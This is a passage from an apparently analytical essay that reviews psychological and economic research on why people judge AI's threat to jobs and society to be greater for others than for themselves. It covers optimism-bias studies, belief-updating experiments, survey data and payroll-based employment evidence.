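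In two of the studies, students at University College London received £5 and learned that they would lose it if they drew a red counter at least once in four attempts. The bag held six counters, one of them red, and the students put each counter back after drawing it, so the true chance of losing was about 52%. Some students estimated their own chance of losing, and others estimated another player's. Neither study found that students rated their own chance as lower than another player's, and in the second, which had clearer instructions, they rated it as higher.

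These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people lower their estimate of an outcome's likelihood simply because they dislike it. They are less informative about perceived control and stereotypes, because a draw from a bag gives nobody any control and has no typical victim. The possible loss was also small, at £5. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the laboratory have to look for information and may do so in a biased way. For example, an accountant could read only articles about why AI will never replace accountants, and then estimate her risk quite fairly from what she had read.

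### How far the defence succeeds

Shepperd, Klein, Waters and Weinstein replied to Harris and Hahn in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They argue that the objections mainly affect one of their four types of unrealistic optimism, the comparative type measured in groups, and are less serious than they seem even for that type.

Shepperd and his co-authors are right that the statistical argument has a limited scope. Smokers who think they are at less risk than non-smokers, or paralegals who expect far fewer job losses than they go on to suffer, are wrong whatever scale they answer on. Harris and colleagues accept that their argument applies directly only to the group comparison. But they add that most research on optimism has relied on that comparison, which Shepperd and his co-authors also recognise, and they think the evidence for the other types is overstated too. Shepperd and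 his co-authors therefore defend the concept of unrealistic optimism better than they defend the evidence for it.

The claim that the objections are not very serious is less convincing. In 2008 Shepperd himself had written, with Hoorens and Smits, that researchers had mostly asked about common good events and rare bad ones, the kinds likely to produce comparative optimism. The Cardiff study also shows how much of the usual pattern depends on which events researchers ask about.

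Rarity cannot fully explain the gap, however. In the pandemic study that asked about both infection and death, participants thought death was much rarer than infection. If rarity alone caused the gap, it should have been larger for death, but participants showed a clear gap only for infection. Perceived control explains this pattern better.

How much this matters for AI depends on the format of the survey questions. The table compares a single comparative question, as in Weinstein's studies, with two separate percentage ratings from a large representative sample.

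| Possible source of a gap | One comparative question, from −3 to +3 | Two ratings from 0 to 100, large representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scale | Gap for rare events | Little or none |
| Too few future victims in the sample | Gap in most small samples | Negligible |
| Regression in estimates of rare events | Gap | Gap |
| Unequal risk, which people judge correctly | Gap, because people at high risk run out of scale | None between the averages |

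The Polish survey on AI used separate ratings, so the most plausible of these effects is regression. It could easily produce a gap as small as the 2.4 points between "you or your closest" and the average citizen. In the disease example, people who thought the base rate was 20% instead of 5% showed a gap of 4 points. For the same to happen in Poland, respondents would have to overestimate how often AI harms the average citizen and also know something about their own exposure. Nobody has shown that they do. If they do, they are still mistaken, but about how common the harm is.

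Unequal risk could also help explain the answers about society that Pew and Clearer Thinking received. The 80 safer workers in the earlier example could reasonably worry more about 14% of their country's workers losing their jobs than about losing their own.

### Learning from good news and bad news

Comparisons with the average person are prone to statistical effects, so in 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues Korn and Dolan developed a test that doesn't use such comparisons. Marks and Baines (2017) describe the test in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*. Participants estimate their own chance of suffering various misfortunes, and after each estimate they see how common the misfortune is among people in similar circumstances. Later they make the estimates again.

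Sharot's team found that people changed their risk estimates more after good news than after bad. For example, a woman who puts her chance of being a victim of card fraud at 40% and learns that the base rate is 30% might lower her estimate to 32%. If she had started at 20%, the same base rate would have been bad news, and she might have raised her estimate only to 23%. This asymmetry would explain how people could stay optimistic for years despite repeated evidence that they shouldn't.

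In 2016 Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and two others argued that this asymmetry was also a statistical effect. One of their objections was that the test can count good news as bad. Garrett and Sharot's *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) illustrates this with someone who puts his own chance of being robbed at 10% and the chance for people like him at 40%, then learns that the true figure for people like him is 30%. The test counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, but to him it is good news because robbery is rarer than he thought.

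The man put his own chance of being robbed at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and other people's at 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. He therefore thinks his odds are one sixth of theirs. The new figure of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and one sixth of that is 1 to 14, or about 6.7%. He should lower his estimate from 10% to about 6.7%, but the test would count this correct reasoning as a failure to learn from bad news.

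Garrett and Sharot reply that two earlier studies had asked participants about the average person's risk as well as their own. When the researchers used those answers to sort good news from bad, people still learned more from the good news. Garrett and Sharot also used Bayes' theorem to calculate how far each of 32 participants should have changed their estimates, and found that people were further from the correct answer after bad news. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, by Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, reports a similar result. Its 27 participants changed their estimates by about 1 point more after good news than after bad, whereas ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs would have changed theirs by about 1 point more after bad news.

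Shah's team found that people seemed pessimistic about good events, because they learned more from bad news, such as hearing that a good event was rarer than they thought. If people seem optimistic about bad events but pessimistic about good ones, the design of the test is the likely cause.

Garrett and Sharot agree that a design can have this effect, but they blame the events that Shah's team chose. In two of the team's experiments, most of the events had base rates well below 50%. If the true rate is 20%, someone who guessed too high can be off by up to 80 points, but someone who guessed too low can be off by at most 20. People tend to change their estimates more when they were further off. With rare events, they will therefore change them most when they learn that the event is less likely than they thought, which is good news about a disease but bad news about a lottery win.

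To test this, Garrett and Sharot simulated respondents who chose a first estimate at random and then moved it a random part of the way towards the true figure. With the base rates that Shah's team had used, these respondents appeared optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones in all 1,000 simulated experiments. With base rates centred on 50%, a difference appeared in only about 5% of experiments, the rate expected by chance.

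This weakens Shah's evidence of pessimism but confirms his more general point that the test can make random guessing look like optimism. Garrett and Sharot reply that earlier studies had kept the errors equal after good and bad news or corrected for the difference. They also ran a new study on everyday events in the coming month, such as an argument with a relative, using base rates from their own survey of 227 people. Participants learned more from good news than from bad, whether the event itself was good or bad. Marks and Baines kept closer to Shah's design but made the errors more equal, and also found optimistic learning in a test that included good events.

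The dispute then moved to events that are neither good nor bad. In 2022 a group that again included Shah, Harris and Hahn reported that people changed their estimates more when they learned a neutral event was less likely than they had thought than when they learned it was more likely. People have no reason to hope a neutral event won't happen, so this result would point to a general preference for lower numbers, which looks like optimism when the event is a misfortune.

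Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data and repeated the study with 100 people. They asked about neutral events, such as how likely participants were to buy laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They found no difference between upward and downward changes in people's estimates.

Their title slightly overstates the evidence. On three of the four measures they list, the original data showed a clear difference in only the first of four experiments, but the combined results fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. On the remaining measure, the combined results were well past that threshold. Their study also used a different answer scale and different base rates, which they considered necessary to remove flaws in the original. It is good evidence that their version of the test has no built-in bias toward lower numbers,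 but weaker evidence that the 2022 result was a fluke.

Any tendency to learn more from good news than from bad is small. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, a 2025 study, tested 604 people and found a difference of 0.16 standard deviations in favour of good news. About 47% of participants gave more weight to good news, 33% to bad news, and 20% treated the two alike. A tendency this weak and inconsistent could add to a self–other gap over the years but is unlikely to account for all of it.

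Nobody can yet run this test properly on most of the harms people expect from AI, because the true base rates are unknown. A worker who hardly changes her mind after reading an alarming forecast of job losses may be avoiding bad news, or she may reasonably doubt the forecast.

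## The view that self and society are judged from different information

People may also worry more about society than about themselves because they learn about the two in different ways. A court interpreter knows how many bookings she had last month and whether her local court has tried out translation software. She learns about workers in the rest of the country mostly from the news. If the news is full of layoffs while she still has plenty of bookings, she may conclude that AI is bad for workers but that she will be fine. This conclusion doesn't require self-deception or depend on how a pollster designs the answer scale.

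Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed an explanation of this kind in 1984. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the mass media affect people's sense of risk, and Tyler and Cook suspected that the answer depended on whose risk people were judging. According to their "impersonal impact hypothesis", news reports change how common or important people think a problem is in society, but not how much danger they think they are in themselves, which they judge mainly from direct experience. In three studies testing the hypothesis, Tyler and Cook found that the two judgements were distinct and that media reports mainly affected the one about society.

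On this account, each judgement can be reasonable and still be wrong. A newspaper is more likely to report that one company has dismissed 500 people than that 500 companies have hired one person each, so its readers may overestimate the harm to workers. The interpreter's diary is accurate, but it covers only one job and the past. In Jefferson and colleagues' terms, her beliefs could be false without being irrational.

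The account also allows for people who worry more about themselves than about society. A copywriter would be expected to do so if her agency had replaced half her department with software while newspapers were calling AI overhyped. Hardly anyone in the Clearer Thinking study showed this pattern. Either very few participants had received bad news about their own prospects by October 2025, or something besides information kept their personal concern low.

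### How much people rely on the news

Later research has cast doubt on how much the news shapes even judgements about society. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg concluded that nobody had clearly shown that media content affects perceived risk. He also thought that how easily examples come to mind, which news coverage might influence, explained only a minor part of perceived risk.

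Thorsten Pachur, a psychologist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), re-examined the well-known claim that people overestimate how often dramatic causes of death, such as road accidents, kill because the media report on them so much. TUM's *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024) summarises his results. The media gave dramatic deaths disproportionate attention, but in the combined data of three studies, people were no more likely to overestimate dramatic causes than undramatic ones. Deaths among people they knew influenced their estimates more than media coverage did. Pachur told TUM that the media can still influence how people see risks, but that distorted coverage doesn't necessarily distort their judgement.

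This fits poorly with Tyler and Cook's hypothesis, because the number of people who die of something each year is a fact about society, and people seem to have estimated it partly from their own acquaintances. The problem may be smaller for AI. Most adults have known several people who died of cancer or heart disease, but until recently few can have known anyone who lost a job to AI, so they had little but the news to go on. If so, the hypothesis should fit new hazards better than familiar ones, and fit AI less well as people see more of its effects around them.

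### Personal and general risk in Sweden

*Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) reviews Sjöberg's years of research comparing what he called personal risk, the risk to oneself, with general risk, the risk to other people. People rate most hazards as riskier for others than for themselves, but the difference is large for smoking and small for nuclear power. In one study of food, people ranked the hazards in the opposite order when they thought of themselves instead of others. Sjöberg also found that people who are not told whose risk to rate seem to rate general risk. If a poll question about the dangers of AI doesn't specify whose risk to rate, the answers may therefore reveal little about how much danger people think they themselves are in.

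The difference between general and personal risk was closely related to perceived control. According to Sjöberg, people who think a hazard is controllable tend to discount other people's ability or willingness to control it.

In spring 1999, Sjöberg and his colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about information technology, and about two thirds returned the questionnaire. For most technologies he had studied, people had rated the risk to themselves about as high as the risk to people in general. Information technology instead resembled smoking and drinking, in that people saw dangers such as computer viruses and card fraud as mainly other people's problem. Sjöberg inferred that they believed they could protect themselves, but he left open whether they were right.

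Only 2% to 3% of the respondents had had a bad experience with information technology, while the media gave every major computer virus a lot of attention. Tyler and Cook would have predicted the same gap from this combination of reassuring experience and alarming news, without referring to control. Nuclear power is harder for them to explain. Hardly anyone has first-hand experience of a nuclear accident, and the news has covered the subject for decades, so if news affected only judgements about society, the gap should be wide.

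The hypothesis can still be true if people rely on the news to judge their own risk when they have no experience of it. For jobs and AI, however, the two explanations predict much the same thing, because employed people have first-hand evidence about their own work and most of them probably think they have some control over how well they do it.

### A translation rate for American workers

One way to separate the explanations is to look at people with more first-hand experience of AI. Ford (2026) tried this in *Substance or Spectacle?*, a bulletin of the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, using a survey Pew conducted in December 2022. Rainie, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, had reported that 62% of the 11,004 adults surveyed expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, while only 28% expected a major impact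 on themselves. Ford analysed the 5,145 employed people who gave definite answers to both questions and had no other missing data. Of these, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% on themselves.

In slightly simplified notation, his basic equation is:

p = θs + βx + ε

Here *p* is 1 if a worker expects AI to have a major impact on her and 0 if she doesn't, and *s* is the same for workers generally. The term βx adjusts for characteristics such as age, income, education and industry, and ε covers everything the model leaves out. The translation rate, θ, is how much more likely people are to report a major AI impact on themselves if they also report one on workers generally. If the two answers always matched, θ would be 1. Ford estimates that θ averages 0.43 or 0.45, depending on how he weights the respondents.

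Ford points out that a translation rate below 1 does not prove bias. Suppose AI will seriously affect 40 of 100 workers, and every worker knows whether they are among the 40. They disagree only about whether serious effects on 40% of workers would count as a major impact on workers generally, with 70 thinking it would and 30 thinking it wouldn't. If these opinions are unrelated to people's own jobs, 28 of the 70 and 12 of the 30 will expect a major impact on themselves. That is 40% of each group, so the translation rate is zero, even though every worker is right about their own future.

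The rate generally falls below 1 when true exposure differs from one worker to another and is only loosely related to workers' views of the economy. A rate of 1 would not prove that their forecasts are accurate either, because workers might apply the same exaggerated forecast to everyone, including themselves.

Ford therefore asks whether the rate changes when people have more contact with AI. He replaces θ with θ₀ + δh, where *h* is 1 for heavy users (those who interact with AI at least several times a day) and 0 for light users (everyone else). The rate is then θ₀ for light users and θ₀ + δ for heavy users.

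Three explanations of the gap predict different values of δ. If people discount their own risk because it is abstract, using AI should bring the risk to mind more easily, and δ should be positive. If people reason towards the conclusion they want, heavy users should treat AI's failures as proof that it can't do their job, and δ should be negative. If feeling safer than others is a fixed disposition, use should make no difference, and δ should be zero. Ford bases this last prediction on Weinstein's work and on the third-person effect, the belief that media influence other people more than oneself.

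To make the comparison fairer, Ford reweighted the light users to match the heavy users in age, income, education, industry and other recorded characteristics. The table shows his model's predictions of the share of people in each group who expect a major impact on themselves.

| View of AI's impact on workers generally | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Not major | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Major | 48.7% | 59.1% |
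| Translation rate (the difference as a proportion) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The difference of 0.10 between the two rates is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when Ford controlled for every other characteristic. He concludes that experience makes the risk salient, and that most workers expect AI to affect others more than themselves only because they lack that experience.

Even if Ford is right about the cause, the effect is modest. He measures the gap as 1 − θ, which is 0.60 for light users and 0.50 for heavy users, so heavy use closes only about a sixth of it. According to Pew Research Center's *36% of Americans say they interact with AI at least several times a day* (2026), the share of adults who report that much contact rose from 27% in December 2022 to 36% in February 2026. On Ford's estimate, that increase would raise the average translation rate by only about 0.01.

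The sign of δ also identifies the cause less clearly than Ford suggests. A bookkeeper who tries an AI tool and sees it botch her accounts has a reason to feel safer that doesn't depend on motivated reasoning. If the tool does her accounts well, she has a new reason to worry, which is different from an old worry coming to mind more easily. Several of these processes could also operate at once, and δ would then show only which was stronger.

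Ford thinks the strongest rival explanation is that heavy users have jobs that are more exposed to AI. He argues that greater exposure should make them more concerned for themselves whatever they expect for workers generally, and the top row of the table shows no such increase. But exposure probably increases personal concern only among people who expect AI to have a major impact in general, which is the pattern Ford found. A web designer who thinks AI is a fad will expect little effect on her job, however exposed it is. Her colleague who thinks AI will transform the economy has reason to expect their jobs to be among the first affected.

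He acknowledges that he cannot separate this possibility from salience without data on the tasks people do. He adjusts for industry using only 11 broad categories, so a programmer and a receptionist at the same bank are in the same group.

### What the heavy users were using

The survey is also a poor test of experience with today's AI. Pew questioned people between 12 and 18 December 2022. Virtualization Review's *AI in the Workplace* (2023) notes that this was less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT and well before GPT-4. Search Engine Journal's *Americans Know About ChatGPT But Few Use It, Survey Finds* describes a later Pew survey in which only 14% of adults had ever used ChatGPT. About 35% of Ford's workers count as heavy users, so few of them can have been thinking of chatbots like ChatGPT. Ford imagines a heavy user who has watched the tools make things up and then quickly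 improve, which fits a worker in 2026 much better than one in 2022.

Pew asked people how often they interacted with AI, which covers far more than deliberate use. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports that the same survey tested whether people could recognise AI in six everyday examples, including spam filters, fitness trackers and music recommendations. Of those who got all six right, 44% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those who got no more than two right. Many people in both groups must have had spam filters, so some of the difference probably comes from knowing what counts as AI rather than from using it more.

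That makes Ford's result ambiguous evidence for Tyler and Cook's hypothesis. Someone can learn from a newspaper that a spam filter is a form of AI. If many heavy users were people who read a lot about technology, their higher translation rate would suggest that news affects judgements about oneself, contrary to the hypothesis.

The other questions have problems too. Ford describes people who expected a "major impact" as concerned, but an impact can be welcome. Rainie and colleagues found that 16% of adults expected AI in the workplace to help them more than hurt them, and 15% expected the reverse. Heavy users may have expected AI to change their work without fearing for their jobs.

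Ford also excluded 1,033 workers who were unsure or gave no answer, about 16% of employed respondents. He reports that they closely resembled the others in recorded characteristics. But people who can't say what AI will do to their own work are the ones whose lack of first-hand information matters most to his argument.

Finally, people were not assigned to use AI heavily or lightly, and Ford's reweighting adjusts only for the characteristics Pew recorded. He accepts that people who already connect AI with their own work may use it more for that reason. He describes the result as a robust pattern in how the two answers vary together, which is a safer conclusion than his prediction that the rest of the workforce will follow the heavy users.

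### An experiment with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment that avoided the problem of self-selection by randomly assigning who used ChatGPT. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. They asked everyone to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge the persuasiveness of two opposing texts and answer questions about a difficult passage. They told about half to use ChatGPT for these tasks and the rest not to use it. Participants then rated how likely they were to lose their job within five years to AI or other software, or to a person with better technological skills.

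On average, using ChatGPT changed neither fear, although most users found it useful or very useful. Users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the others to see AI as good for people like them and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to consider it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

The average hides differences by education. Among people without a degree, the share who feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills rose from 6% to 14%. Among graduates it fell from 11% to 8%, a change small enough to be chance. These differences are less certain than the overall result because the researchers had to divide their sample to find them, but they suggest that the same half hour with a chatbot can lead people to different conclusions about their own prospects.

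The experiment provides less evidence about concern for other people, because the researchers did not ask how many other workers would lose their jobs. They inferred this concern from views on policy. People who had used ChatGPT were more supportive of government-funded training and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit but worried about workers who would not. That is possible, but they may instead have found ChatGPT useful and wanted everyone to learn how to use it.

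The results don't directly contradict Ford's. His heavy users were more likely to expect a major impact on themselves, and the British users were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs, so both groups may have expected AI to change their work for the better. The experiment makes it harder to claim that experience reliably makes people see AI as a danger to themselves. But it gave participants little added experience with AI. The median participant finished the whole survey in 28 minutes, and the comparison group also had ChatGPT accounts, although most participants rarely or never used them. Watching AI take over parts of their job for months could affect people very differently.

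### When the judgement about society is the inflated one

If people learn about themselves and society from different sources, the gap might arise because news exaggerates the harm to society, while people's views of their own risk are roughly right. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) provide the best evidence for this explanation in *The End of Work Feels Near*. In February and March 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people in the US and Germany who were working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technologies and automation to increase unemployment, and only about 10% expected them to reduce it. Just over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about losing their own job to automation within five years.

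People's concern about unemployment in general was almost unrelated to their concern about their own job, with a correlation below 0.1. Current and past unemployment predicted people's concern about their own job, as did routine work and exposure to computers at work, especially in the US. These factors had little to do with how people expected automation to affect the economy. In the US, concern about the economy depended more on politics, with left-wing respondents more worried about rising unemployment than right-wing respondents with similar jobs and backgrounds. This is close to what Tyler and Cook would predict, although American respondents' politics also affected how worried they were about themselves.

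The low correlation is another reason to be cautious about the translation rate. Ford's figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between workers' two answers, but some of that agreement could come from people giving similar answers to similar questions. Pew had asked about the self and about workers generally in nearly the same words, with the same answer options and the same 20-year horizon. Arntz and colleagues, by contrast, asked about the national unemployment rate at no particular date and about the respondent's own job in the next five years.

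Arntz and colleagues tested whether people were too pessimistic about the economy by giving a random group of respondents a short summary of research. It explained that new technology can make firms more competitive and so create jobs, and cited a study of 17 advanced economies in which robots had not reduced total hours worked. Concern about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a group that received no information, and showed no sign of returning to its earlier level in a follow-up survey. The fall was mainly among people who had started out pessimistic about technology. Another group read that robots had shifted work from less skilled to more skilled workers. This made little difference, probably because nearly 90% of people already expected automation to have unequal effects.

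The experiment shows that a few sentences of evidence can change people's view of the economy. This alone does not show that their earlier view was wrong, since an equally short summary of alarming research might have increased their concern. The claim that they were too pessimistic depends on the research of the time, most of which found that automation had no effect or a slightly positive effect on total employment. Arntz and colleagues acknowledge that some studies found job losses.

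Their evidence about people's view of themselves is less consistent. They think people overestimated their own risk too, because the quarter who were concerned exceeded the share of workers whom researchers considered at high risk over the next one or two decades. This comparison is doubtful, since someone can reasonably be concerned about a 10% chance of losing her job. On a more concrete question, well under 10% of respondents thought that machines could replace at least 70% of their tasks within ten years, which agreed with the researchers' estimates. By that measure, workers judged their own jobs about as the researchers did and exaggerated only the risk to everyone else.

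These surveys predate ChatGPT, and some of their findings apply to today's AI better than others. People probably still judge themselves and society from different information, because they know their own job better than the labour market, whatever the kind of machine. The conclusion that people were too worried about employment does not carry over. A worker who expected AI to raise unemployment in 2019 disagreed with most of the available evidence, but that evidence came largely from studies of robots, computers and automated machine tools. Arntz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the effects of systems like ChatGPT were still largely unknown.

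Relying on first-hand experience instead can also mislead, as the history of office computers shows. Sjöberg recalls that many people in the early 1980s feared what the personal computer would do to office work, but soon found word processing easy and their jobs more pleasant. He counts this as a fear that experience did not support. But he also mentions that many secretarial jobs gradually disappeared. Only the secretaries who kept their jobs could report that the computer had improved their work.

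## Job loss: whether workers are wrong about their own exposure

Americans are much more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to worry about their own. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of adults say AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In a separate Gallup poll, 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026) and 15% in 2021 (Gallup, *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*, 2023). Both concerns grew by six or seven points over the past year, so the gap between them barely changed.

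The polling company YouGov and Udemy, which sells online courses, asked more than 4,500 adults in the US, the UK, India and Brazil both kinds of question. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* gives results for two of the countries. In the UK, 70% were concerned about AI's effect on the economy and 39% about its effect on their own occupation. In the US, the figures were 72% and 47%. These gaps of 31 and 25 points are wide, but about half the size of Gallup's. One reason may be that YouGov asked about concern both times, while Gallup's figures compare what people expect for the country with what they worry about for themselves.

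The pattern does not hold in every country. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in four countries with support from Google DeepMind, where he works. British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, but Danish workers, and especially Indian ones, thought the opposite. His measure of personal threat is broad because it includes AI's effect on the number of jobs in the respondent's whole industry, and the Indian sample was entirely online. Even so, if a universal wish to feel safe caused the gap, the same gap should have appeared in all four countries.

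### Questions about different events

One of Gallup's figures concerns jobs across the whole country over ten years, and the other concerns the respondent's own job in the near future. Suppose 100 workers answered as Gallup's respondents did, and employment among them then fell by 10% because ten lost their jobs. All 79 who had expected fewer jobs would be right, and at least 63 of the 73 who had not worried about their own jobs would still be employed.

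Employment can also fall without dismissals. If employers stopped replacing people who retire, a tenth of all jobs could disappear over several years while everyone who wanted to keep their job did. This would hurt people looking for work, most of whom are left out of a poll of workers.

The gap is also smaller when polls ask about the household instead of the respondent alone. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026 found that 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or another member of their household out of work, while 37% did not. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) reports that worry was similar across age groups and education levels but higher among Democrats (61%) than Republicans (47%). Like the Polish question about "you or your closest", the household question covers several people's risks. It also lets people without jobs express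 worry about someone else's, as when a retired woman worries about her son's. In the closest question about society, from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% were concerned that too many people would lose their jobs, according to beSpacific's *Most Americans worry AI will permanently displace workers, poll finds*. That is 18 points above the household figure, compared with a gap of 52 points in Gallup's data.

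Small changes to a question also affect answers about the country as a whole. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of respondents expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Gallup's figure was higher, at 79%, even though it asked about a period half as long. Pew separately counted the 14% who were not sure.

The figures vary even more for questions about the respondent's own job. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* uses four waves of Gallup's panel of US workers between 2023 and early 2026. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports on an Ipsos survey of 1,533 Americans in the workforce. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Workers Are Worried Their Skills Won't Keep Up* (2026) reports on a survey by the testing organisation ETS and The Harris Poll.

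| What workers said about their own job | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New technology is very likely to eliminate it (Makridis) | Five years | 3–4% in most waves |
| AI will replace it (Groundwork Collaborative) | Not given | 5% of high earners, 10% of low earners |
| New technology is somewhat or very likely to eliminate it (Makridis) | Five years | 19% in early 2026 |
| They worry that technology could make it obsolete (Saad) | Near future | 27% |
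| AI is at least somewhat likely to replace it (Jacobs, four countries) | Ten years | 37% |
| They fear becoming obsolete because they lack skills (Ohio Manufacturers’ Association) | Not given | 58% |

People can worry about a loss they think unlikely, so someone could consistently belong to the 27% but not the 19%. Knowing that a person is worried therefore tells us little about whether she has judged the odds correctly.

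### Who has lost work so far

Payroll records provide the most detailed evidence on what has happened to jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month, and sorted occupations into five groups using ratings of how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the researchers see no evidence of widespread job losses.

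Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

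Firms produced this shortfall mostly by hiring fewer young people, and less through increased departures. A 24-year-old programmer with a job may therefore be right to feel fairly safe in it, even if a classmate with the same degree gets no replies to her applications. AI may have harmed the classmate, but Gallup does not count her as a worker, and she cannot know whether AI was the reason.

AI is probably responsible for some of the shortfall, though nobody can yet say how much. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the entire shortfall. Their summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), notes that the shortfall shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the shortfall is smaller in national surveys. But it grew from 15% to 19% between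 July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the US and the UK, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon reports on his survey of 1,250 employed Americans. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they connected with it. Every respondent had a job at the time, so the survey left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still out of work. Unemployed people do seem more likely to report harm. In the Groundwork Collaborative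 survey, 41% of them said AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of people with jobs.

The people missing from Dixon's survey cannot change the result much. Unemployment was about 4% when he ran it. Even if AI had caused all of that unemployment, which it certainly did not, only about 7% of the workforce would have lost a job to AI. This estimate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and it relies on workers knowing why they lost their jobs. But it is well below the 22% of workers who worried in 2023 that technology would make their job obsolete, so judged by the following three years, American workers as a group were not complacent.

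### How workers judge their exposure

Three years of job losses cannot show whether workers underestimate their future risk. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) compares what workers believe about their work with an expert assessment of it, using an index from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Experts list the core tasks of each occupation, and the index is the percentage that they judge a computer or computer-controlled machine could perform entirely by itself.

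In May and June 2022, researchers asked 3,012 employed Germans what percentage of the tasks in their own occupation machines could do. About 68% guessed too low, 21% guessed too high and 11% came within five points. In occupations where machines could do less than half of the tasks, the median guess was 20% and the median true figure was 25%. In occupations where they could do half or more, the median guess was 30% and the median true figure was 75%. The people whose work was easiest to automate were therefore the most wrong, and they seem to have barely noticed that it was easier to automate than other people's.

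This is the clearest evidence that workers underrate their own exposure, but it doesn't show that they feel safer than other people, because Lergetporer and colleagues did not ask them how much of other people's work machines could do. A bank clerk who thinks computers can do 30% of her job and 30% of everybody else's badly underestimates computers but has no self–other gap.

Two other results do suggest a gap between what people expect for others and for themselves. About 66% of respondents thought employees in general would need more training, but only 50% thought so of people in their own occupation. The researchers also cite a finding that 54% of Germans expected economic change to produce more losers than winners, while 27% saw themselves as losers. Both of these German expectations could be accurate. If 27% of people lost, 20% gained and the rest noticed little difference, losers would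 outnumber winners.

An experiment in the same survey tested whether people lacked information. The researchers told a random group what share of their occupation's core tasks machines could do, then asked everyone about their own job. Without the information, people thought machines could do 27% of their core tasks on average, while the figure for their occupations was 52%. The information raised their estimates by only 5 points, or by 13 points in the most automatable occupations. Some people will have had good reason to give a lower estimate, because the index counts every core task equally. A clerk who spends nearly all day calming angry customers, for example, can be harder to replace than her job title suggests. But such cases seem unlikely to be common enough to explain the remaining 20-point gap.

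The index also measures what machines could do, which is a poor guide to whom employers will dismiss. It rates the work of German tax clerks as 100% automatable, yet German firms have struggled for years to hire them, according to *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025). A tax clerk who thinks 40% of her work could be automated may underestimate the software but still be right to expect to keep her job. However, the figures that Lergetporer and colleagues used reflected the technology of 2019. Language models can now do much more office work, so a worker whose estimate hasn't changed is further from the truth.

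Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax advisers in their role as employers. The advisers underestimated how much of their profession's work software could take over. When they saw the expert figures, they revised their estimates more for clerks (100%) and assistants (80%) than for tax advisers (62%) and auditors (57%). They may have found bad news about themselves harder to accept than bad news about their staff, but they also revised less for auditors, a separate occupation, so they may just think highly of senior work. They may also have had less to correct for senior staff, because the expert figures for them were lower.

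### Expected job loss and actual job loss

Workers tend to overestimate their risk of job loss in studies that ask for their estimates and then track who loses their job. Dickerson and Green (2012) found that employees, on average, overestimated this risk. In Germany, Balleer, Duernecker and Forstner (2026) found that workers overestimated their chance of leaving their job within two years by about 6 percentage points, or 45%. This implies that they expected a risk of about 19% when the true rate was about 13%. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a study from Australia's central bank, grouped workers by their estimates and found that in every group, job losses were less frequent than the workers had predicted.

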